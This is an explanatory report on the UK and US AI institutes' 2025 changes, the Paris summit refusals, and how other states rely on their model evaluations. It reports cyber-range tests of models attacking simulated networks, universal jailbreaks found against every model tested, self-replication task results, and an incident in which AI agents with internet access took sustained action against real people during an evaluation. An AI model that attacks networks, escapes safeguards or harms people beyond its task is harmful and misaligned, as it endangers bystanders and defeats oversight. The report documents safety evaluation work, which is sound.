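# The 2025 changes to the UK and US AI institutes, and what they mean for states that rely on their tests

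## What do the AI institutes do, and how do other states rely on them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and CAISSI in autumn 2026. "The UK institute" and "the US centre" are safer labels because they fit each body under all its names.

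Other governments care about these two bodies because few governments can do the same work themselves. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, and people nearly everywhere use them. A finance ministry that wants to protect its country's banks from AI-assisted hackers needs to know how well current models can hack. If nobody at home can measure that, the ministry will look to somebody abroad who can. A relying state is one that uses another state's tests, either in place of its own or alongside them.

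### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards (the filters and training that make it refuse harmful requests) work. The UK institute has made heavy use of "The Last Ones", a test of hacking ability. The test takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which experts have arranged weaknesses into a chain that an attacker can follow. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The testers give the model a foothold in the network and instruct it to attack. Gaining full control from there takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model works until it finishes or reaches a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The testers usually repeat this ten times and record how far the model gets.

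In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Three months later, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same range. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

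The testers concluded that both models could attack small, weakly defended company networks on their own, once somebody had given them access. They did not conclude that either model could break into a well-defended network. The simulated network has no defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route for the model to find. A minister who hears only that "AI can now take over company networks" misses these limits, which matter most for policy.

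The UK institute then built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The institute expected the range to last, but on 1 December 2026 its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AI Security Institute, 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model had failed every time.

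The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public launch. This is pre-deployment testing, and an outside body cannot do it alone. An unreleased model sits on its developer's computers, so the developer has to grant access. The developer also has to supply a version with the safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did here. If a model with working safeguards refuses to attack the network, the testers learn something about the safeguards and very little about what an attacker who got round them could do. (The reverse caution applies when reading the result: the institute warned that it does not describe the model as the public meets it.)

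The Kimi K3 assessment gives some idea of what testers can do with a model that is already public. The testers needed no early access, but because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They published a week after the model's release, which was quick but too late to inform a decision about whether to release it.

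Developers cooperate voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. They note that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days.

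Besides access to models, testing requires people to design the tests, get the best performance out of the model and read through what it did. By February 2024 the UK institute had hired two dozen researchers and formed partnerships with 22 organisations, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). The work also needs secure facilities. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. The agents had been given internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

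Some tests also require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent or a warhead would help an attacker, the tester must know the right answer, and governments keep much of that information secret. The US centre therefore led a taskforce on national security testing, TRAINS, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Most states have no equivalent group.

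### The original mandates

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government announced in April 2023. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). It launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies met to discuss the risks of the most advanced models.

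The UK's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT defined the institute's mission as being to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release for the launch, describes risks ranging "from social harms like bias and misinformation, to the most unlikely but extreme risk", which is that humanity loses control of AI altogether.

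DSIT turned this range into four areas for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, manipulation, discrimination and effects on democracy
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily an attacker can break their safeguards
- loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

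The department also defined two terms that became important later. It defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating all harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to individuals or to the whole world, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack. Both were in scope, but in 2023 security was a much narrower concept than safety.

The US centre also dates from November 2023. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), it grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI the month before, and was meant to support the tasks that the order gave the Commerce Department. It was based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. In May 2024 the centre set out its purpose in a document called Strategic Vision. It aimed, among other goals, to "advance the science of AI safety" and to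 spread good safety practice. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarised the reasoning behind it in two principles, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science".

The US mandate put science and standards first, whereas the British one began with a list of harms. The US centre also had a national purpose from the beginning, so states that rely on it would be wrong to remember it as a neutral scientific service in 2024. In the same release, the department wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", and the government later justified the TRAINS taskforce partly as a way to maintain American leadership in AI.

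Neither body is a regulator. DSIT said the UK institute would not determine regulation, designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for any decision to release one. NIST develops measurements and guidance that companies may follow or ignore. The US centre relied on voluntary agreements for access to models, which developers had no legal duty to provide for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*.

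Both mandates had a weak legal basis. The UK's came from a ministerial policy paper, and the US one came from a president's direction to a department. A later government could change either one without its legislature's approval.

### The Network

International sharing was part of the plan from the start. The UK institute already had partnerships with the US centre and with Singapore on the day it launched. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of AI safety institutes based on it. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy had signed the statement and looked like possible members, but that the US government named Kenya as the final founding member in September.

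The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) held its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US centre was the first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

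The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations and the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". It sets four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The testing priority covers joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate", or a close variant, qualifies all four priorities. The members promised to try to share results, but none acquired a right to see another member's.

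In the institutes' first joint exercise, experts from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, on general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its handling of several languages. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Two competent institutes can therefore get different scores from the same model, and a state that adopts a score without knowing the method behind it does not fully know what the score means.

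### Four forms of reliance

A state relies on a foreign body when it gives weight to that body's findings but remains responsible for its own decisions. It can read published results as information, use the body's methods and tools, receive unpublished results in confidence, or formally recognise a foreign finding as equivalent to its own. Each of these forms of reliance requires more of the foreign body than the one before.

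Reading published results is the least demanding way to rely on a foreign body's tests. The body only has to keep testing, keep publishing, and describe its methods well enough for outsiders to judge them. The Kimi K3 assessment is a fair example, as it gives the number of attempts, the token budget, the state of the safeguards and the ways in which the cyber range differs from a real network. The Network's members have since agreed on similar principles, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Under these principles, evaluators should state their objective in advance, explain their choices and report their uncertainty. They should also consider performance across languages, because safeguards may work differently from one to another. This matters to relying states whose citizens use the models in languages other than English.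 A state that only reads published results cannot choose what is tested, so it will get no new results on bias if the foreign body stops testing for it.

A state that relies on a foreign body's methods and tools needs that body to release them in working order, document them and keep them up to date. The UK institute's main contribution of this kind is Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In one respect this is the most durable of the four forms of reliance, because a state that has copied open-source software keeps it whatever happens in the UK. But the state must bring its own staff, computers and access to models, which many relying states lack. Tests also go out of date quickly. No model had finished the test The Last Ones before April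 2026, but by late July four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had done so. Without a supply of new tests, a framework loses much of its value within a year or so. The most dangerous tests may never be made public. The Network's members left open how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability.

Confidential sharing can fill some of that gap by giving a government details that would be unsafe to publish, perhaps before the model is released. To share them, the foreign institute needs early access to the model, permission to pass on what it learned, and a trusted channel to the receiving government. Permission must come from the developer where commercial secrets are involved, and from its country's security agencies where classified knowledge is. DSIT's founding document foresaw sharing outcomes with other countries where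 the models would be in use, but only where this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately", and the UK would decide when that was possible. A relying state also cannot check a private briefing against other people's reading of it, so it depends on the institute's candour as well as its competence.

Recognition is the strongest form of reliance, in which a state accepts a foreign finding as if its own authorities had made it, much as many countries accept one another's driving licences. This would be reasonable only if the foreign body had fixed criteria, results definite enough to accept or reject, protection from political pressure over individual findings, and a duty to warn its partners before changing the test. The institutes' founding documents provide for none of these, and neither the British nor the American institute was set up to issue a safety certificate that another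 government could recognise. DSIT wrote that the UK institute's evaluations are not a "pass/fail test", and that they may be unable to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to assure anyone that its safeguards work.

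## Why did the US and UK not sign the Paris declaration?

On 11 February 2025, the UK and the US declined to sign a joint declaration on artificial intelligence that other governments signed at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Paris was the third in the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, and both countries had signed similar declarations at the earlier ones, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Three days later, the UK removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. Only the British government explained its refusal to sign, and the objections that reporters attributed to the Americans were very different, so these events do not show that the two governments were backing away from AI safety for the same reason.

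### What the signatories agreed

The declaration's full title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories affirm six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025): wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"; and closer international cooperation on governance.

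In the declaration, nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI". The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. In one short paragraph on safety near the end, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there and promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity". They do not mention the AI safety institutes, and their closest reference to testing is the word "audit" in a list of activities the new platform is meant to support.

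The declaration was not binding. It contains no deadlines, no penalties and no procedure for checking whether governments followed it. Some coverage made it sound stronger. Law Gazette, for example, quoted a requirement for "a strong, inclusive global governance framework", but those words are not in the official text, which calls for dialogue and "global reflection" on governance.

Reports of the number of signatories range from 57 to 61. The official list has 60: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same 60. The figure of 57 probably comes from an English release with the same date, Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The origin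 of the figure of 61 in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* is less clear.

China signed the declaration, and so did all eight members of the Network other than the UK and the US. The Network had held its first meeting less than three months earlier.

### The British reasons

On the day, a British government spokesperson told the BBC that the UK had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Two ministers later gave the same reasons in almost the same words, one in a written answer to the House of Lords two weeks later (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) and the other in a letter in July (Twycross, 2025).

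Both complaints have some basis in the text. The declaration never mentions national security, and the word "secure" appears only in a list of desirable qualities. Its passages on governance are vague about who should do what. But a vague, non-binding text is usually easy to sign, and the UK government said it agreed with much of the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

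Other accounts suggest that the UK also found parts of the text too strict. A Downing Street spokesman said it did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Unique Tokens reported that a person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", and PYMNTS reported that a government source cited specific language the UK could not get amended. In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) confirms that the UK tried to negotiate text balancing opportunity with security and could not reach agreement on all of it. These accounts may all be true, since the UK could have found some passages too loose and others too strict.

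The UK government has been slow to identify the passages. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words it had wanted removed. Lord Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). The July letter, sent to a different peer, repeated the two general reasons and named no passage.

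The UK may have been following the US, though Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US". In *Expert Comment* that month, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attributed the refusal both to alignment with Washington and to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The timing is consistent with the UK following the US, and the government had a motive, since it was courting American investment and hoping to avoid tariffs. But nobody has produced direct evidence that it did so, and the UK's wish for more clarity on global governance is unlikely to have come from the Trump administration.

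The UK did sign other, narrower agreements in Paris, though accounts also conflict on this point. The government's statement on the day and the July letter both refer to agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Clark's answer to Parliament adds a third, on AI's impact on the workforce.

### The American silence

Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain its decision, and Law Gazette wrote that the US had declined to give its reasons. The best public evidence of those reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit that day.

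In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the assembled leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the US the partner of choice for other countries, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free from "ideological bias", and that the administration would pursue AI policies that created jobs for American workers.

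Vance was open to international rules, so long as they fostered AI rather than strangled it. He objected much more strongly to foreign rules that burdened American companies. Citing reports that governments were "tightening the screws" on these companies, he said that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were the EU's laws on online content and data protection.

The speech gives the administration's general outlook, but its objections to this particular text appear only in press reports, mostly from unnamed people. According to Unique Tokens, an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told reporters that the language on multilateralism had put the US off. A report carried by Storyfa says the US had pushed to remove wording about "inclusive" AI, sustainability and "international frameworks". CSIS adds that the US was reportedly uncomfortable with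 references to diversity and the environment. These reports are consistent with one another and with the speech, so they are probably right, but the US government has not confirmed them.

If these accounts are right, the US thought the declaration said too much about international governance, while the UK complained that it wasn't clear enough about it. Redrafting it to satisfy the UK might well have made the US less willing to sign.

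### Does a missing signature make test results less reliable?

An official in a state that relies on US and UK tests might reason that governments unwilling to sign a mild statement on safe and inclusive AI cannot be trusted to test AI for everyone else.

The best argument against that inference is that the declaration created no duty to test a model, publish a result or share one, so refusing to sign removed no evidence. Whether a score from the UK institute is sound depends on the test, the testers and their access to the model, none of which the declaration determined. The institute published some of its most useful cyber results more than a year after the UK refused to sign. China did sign, but that did not oblige it to test its own companies' models or tell anybody what it found. Officials would therefore learn very little about whose results to use by checking which countries signed.

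The refusals arguably matter because of what they suggest about how the US and UK treat other states. A state that relies on another country's tests receives much of what it gets at the provider's discretion, so it has to judge how the provider regards its obligations to others. Signing the declaration would have required almost nothing of the US and UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that the UK risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the two refusals were perhaps more significant than the declaration itself.

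This signal is weak for the UK. It has signed other agreements and gave at least a general explanation for refusing this one, which is normal for a government.

For the US, the missing signature matters less than Vance's speech. A foreign government might use a US evaluation to justify restricting an American model, for example if the US centre found that the model gave dangerous help to hackers. Vance had told other countries that the US would not accept tighter rules on its companies, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the renamed US centre the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. States that rely on the centre's tests therefore have reason to doubt that the US would volunteer findings that could be used against American firms, though this is not evidence that the centre's scores are wrong.

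The decision not to sign matters more to states that hope for confidential sharing or formal recognition, because they need the continuing goodwill of the US or UK government. States that only read published reports or run open-source tools can largely ignore it.

### What the two governments did next

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. This time both governments endorsed the declaration. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, including China, the UK and the US, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. (Early reports had fewer; Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88.)

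The New Delhi declaration is worded quite differently from the Paris one. It is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the participants describe almost every initiative in it as voluntary, non-binding or both. They refer to "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "governance", "inclusive", "sustainable" and "safety" do not appear. The US accepted this declaration without the disputed language, which fits the reports about what it had disliked a year earlier.

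In the part of the text relevant to testing, the participants recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform to gather tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt. It could help a state run its own evaluations, but like the Paris declaration, it doesn't give anyone a right to another government's results.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and head of the American delegation, made the limits of the endorsement clear in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026): "We totally reject global governance of AI." He presented his position as a continuation of Vance's and criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had committed to launching, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The White House also highlighted the "rejection of global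 governance" in its summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Kratsios offered American technology in place of global governance. He argued that countries could gain "real AI sovereignty" by adopting the best available chips and models and running them under their own control, and he announced finance and technical volunteers to help developing countries do so. This is awkward for a state that relies on US tests, because the government urging it to adopt American AI also runs the centre that would tell it about the weaknesses of American models.

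Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) was more hopeful, treating the endorsement as a possible sign that the US was open to voluntary cooperation while it opposed binding rules and new international bodies. That seems a fair reading of the two summits together. On that reading, the US could still take part in joint tests and share methods, but it would be much less likely to accept an obligation to give other states its findings.

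The UK's position had moved less. After Paris, ministers had promised to be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended the one in New Delhi, according to a UK Parliament hearing shortly afterwards.

The clearest difference between the two countries came just before that summit, with the second International AI Safety Report. The countries at Bletchley had commissioned this series of reports to review the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The UK government commissioned the report, and the UK institute housed its secretariat (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid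 Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

The US had backed the first edition of the report, which named the Commerce Department among its supporters. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the US commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The department did not respond to a request to explain the decision, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the findings or was withdrawing from international commitments in general. The US had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January.

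The independent experts had full control over the report's content, so the lack of American endorsement removed nothing from it. A state that relies on the institutes' tests can still use the report's evidence as before. But if it cites the new edition in an argument with Washington about an American model, it can no longer point out that the US government backed the report.

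## What did the UK change when it renamed its institute?

On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI institute and narrowed its mandate, but the institute's work changed much less. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the UK declined to sign the Paris declaration. A Conservative government had founded the institute in November 2023, and Kyle's Labour government had taken office in July 2024.

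The government explained the change in a press release and a speech on the day of the renaming, and in a letter and a written statement to Parliament ten days later. The explanations are not quite consistent, which makes it harder to tell what the institute is now supposed to do.

### What the government added, excluded and kept

The most concrete addition was a criminal misuse team, which the UK government announced in its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The government also promised to work more closely with the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and with the national security community, including the NCSC.

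In his Munich speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), Kyle also instructed the institute to help lead the testing of models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He praised American companies for taking security seriously and said that the UK had to scrutinise all models. He probably had Chinese models in mind, since he had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek a few minutes earlier. DSIT had already put open-source systems in scope in 2023, so the "open or closed" part was not new.

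Kyle's next sentence matters more to states that rely on the institute's tests: "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies." Allied governments might gain from this arrangement, but it would give nothing to those that relied on published reports. Kyle did not say who the allies were. In the written statement, he repeated the promise to share research with them but left out the remark about secrecy.

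The press release said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which suggests a change, but Kyle's statements imply that the institute had not focused on these subjects before either. In Munich, he used the present tense, saying that its scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), went further and said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

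Freedom of speech was odd to rule out, because DSIT had not listed it among the institute's priorities. DSIT had listed disinformation, manipulation and effects on democracy, which some people regard as a pretext for policing opinion. Kyle may have wanted to reassure them, though he didn't say so.

The government kept the risk that people lose control of AI systems in the institute's work. In the speech, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and listed the question of how AI could undermine human control among the institute's research topics. Kyle (2025) made the same point in the letter he sent on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The press release does not mention the subject,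 and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, first published before the speech, wrongly concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at "AI running amok".

The meaning of "security" changed. In 2023, DSIT had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. If the renamed institute had kept that definition, it would have had to drop most of its work, including its research on biological weapons. Kyle used the word in its everyday sense of protecting the country and its people, and stretched it to cover loss of control.

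### Critics and replies

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. He argued that the previous government had promised to tackle a range of social harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether there was still a plan to deal with them elsewhere. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. In a fuller version of his statement, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he added that the government still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

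AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory. The group saw it as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) instead criticised the institute for "doubling down" on narrow risks. The Center would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

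Kyle replied in his letter that his department was dealing with the worry about bias through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is about adopting AI responsibly across the economy.

This answers Birtwistle's question, since it shows that the government had some plan. But the programmes do not replace what the institute could have done. Kyle did not describe either as testing the most advanced models, or indicate that either had the institute's early access to unreleased ones. They are also domestic schemes, so a foreign government that wants to know whether a new model treats some of its citizens worse than others is unlikely to learn much from them.

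The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave a different reply in the press release, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". His claim is easier to check because the institute had already been publishing its work for a year.

### What the institute had published on bias

The AI Safety Institute had published two small studies of bias, both in its February 2024 account of its approach to evaluations. One repeated a 2023 experiment in which Bianchi and colleagues had shown that image generators reproduce stereotypes. The institute's researchers gave the same prompts to newer and more varied models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures had improved but still showed stereotypes. Some models responded to the prompt "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces.

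The researchers designed the other study themselves. They invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model play the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74%.

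The difference is large, and such advice could affect what people earn. But the figures come from one example and one model. The institute prepared the work as a demonstration for the Bletchley summit and said the purpose of the demonstrations was "not to present robust evaluations research".

The institute was already moving away from bias. In the same document, it said its future work on society would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning what AI does to people's minds and beliefs. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and included nothing on bias.

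Hogarth was still overstating his case. The government had promised at the launch to cover bias and misinformation, and the AI Security Institute's first-anniversary review listed impacts on society among the five things its tests targeted. In October 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on what its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* calls the "broader societal risks" of AI. According to Meyer, the call for applications covered topics such as biased AI in transport and emergency services. Social harms had therefore been part of the institute's work from the start, but bias had been a minor and shrinking part, so the rename mostly removed a promise that the institute had done little to keep.

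### The research agenda before and after

The institute published a new research agenda in May 2025, less than three months after the rename. The table compares this agenda with DSIT's founding paper and the February 2024 plan.

| Topic | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, chemistry and biology | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Not listed separately | Not listed | Separate area |
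| Loss of control | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Strength of safeguards | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Priority | Included | Separate area |
| Effects of widespread AI use on society | Included | Included | Separate area, new for 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Two studies reported, no further plan | Absent |

The institute dropped bias but no other major topic, and it gave research on society more room. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes "societal resilience", which covers topics such as overreliance on AI, disruption of the labour market and the mass spread of AI-generated content. It also includes "human influence", which covers manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. The research on the labour market partly addresses Birtwistle's concern about jobs. In February 2026 the institute reported a pilot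 study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, done alongside a new government unit on the future of work.

Career advice reappears in the new agenda. The institute planned to study whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, but it did not propose to study whether the advice depends on how rich their parents are.

The criminal misuse team was slow to start. The institute advertised for researchers in its blog post *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* (AI Security Institute), and in July 2025, five months after the launch, it was still looking for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). By then, it had already run an early test with other parts of government. They wrote requests for help with crimes, put them to various models in many rewordings,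 and used another model to grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that this test measured only whether models comply, in text, with a single request. In early 2026, it followed with a method for measuring how much models help with three more complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

The institute kept growing. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, according to a progress report by the AI Safety Institute, and more than 30 that May. The AI Security Institute's *About* page now lists over 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The change in budget is less clear. The best-known earlier figure, reported by UKAuthority in 2023, is the £100 million that the government announced for the institute's predecessor, the taskforce. That was a single investment with no annual figure given.

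Some of the leadership also stayed. Hogarth is still chair, and Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who joined in early 2024 to lead the work on societal impacts, is still research director. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. His background fits the new name, but a body that has to handle classified knowledge might well have chosen a director from GCHQ even under the old name.

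The AI Security Institute also published more often after the rename, going from about two blog posts a month to three or four. Its *Blog* lists 23 posts in the year before the rename and 72 between then and late October 2026. No title or summary from either period mentions bias.

In November and December 2024, the institute and the US centre published joint evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After that, the institute's blog has no similar report on the capabilities of a single named model until April 2026. The institute was still testing models in the meantime, and in November 2025 it reported how several named Claude models behaved in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). States that relied only on its published results still got less evidence about particular products for well over a year, but nothing shows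 that the rename caused this.

### What the renamed institute found

The AI Security Institute's main public output of 2025 was its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The testers normally ran each task ten times per model. In these tests, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks, which call for one to three years of professional experience, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Their success rate on 11 tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power and passing banks' identity checks, rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

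The testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, and found one for every system they tried. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

A whole chapter is about society. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Another survey, of nearly 2,500 voters, found that 32% of chatbot users had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran an experiment comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches and found that the two had almost the same effect on what people knew about politics, though it cautioned that other studies had found otherwise. It also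 published a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants in *Science* (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). In 2023, all of this would have come under DSIT's heading of "societal impacts". Kyle's exclusion of "freedom of speech" evidently did not stop the institute from studying political speech by AI.

The main weakness of the trends report for states that rely on the institute's tests is that it doesn't name the models or companies. The institute says it aimed to illustrate general trends rather than compare products. A government can use the report to argue for spending more on cyber defence, but not to decide which model its hospitals should buy.

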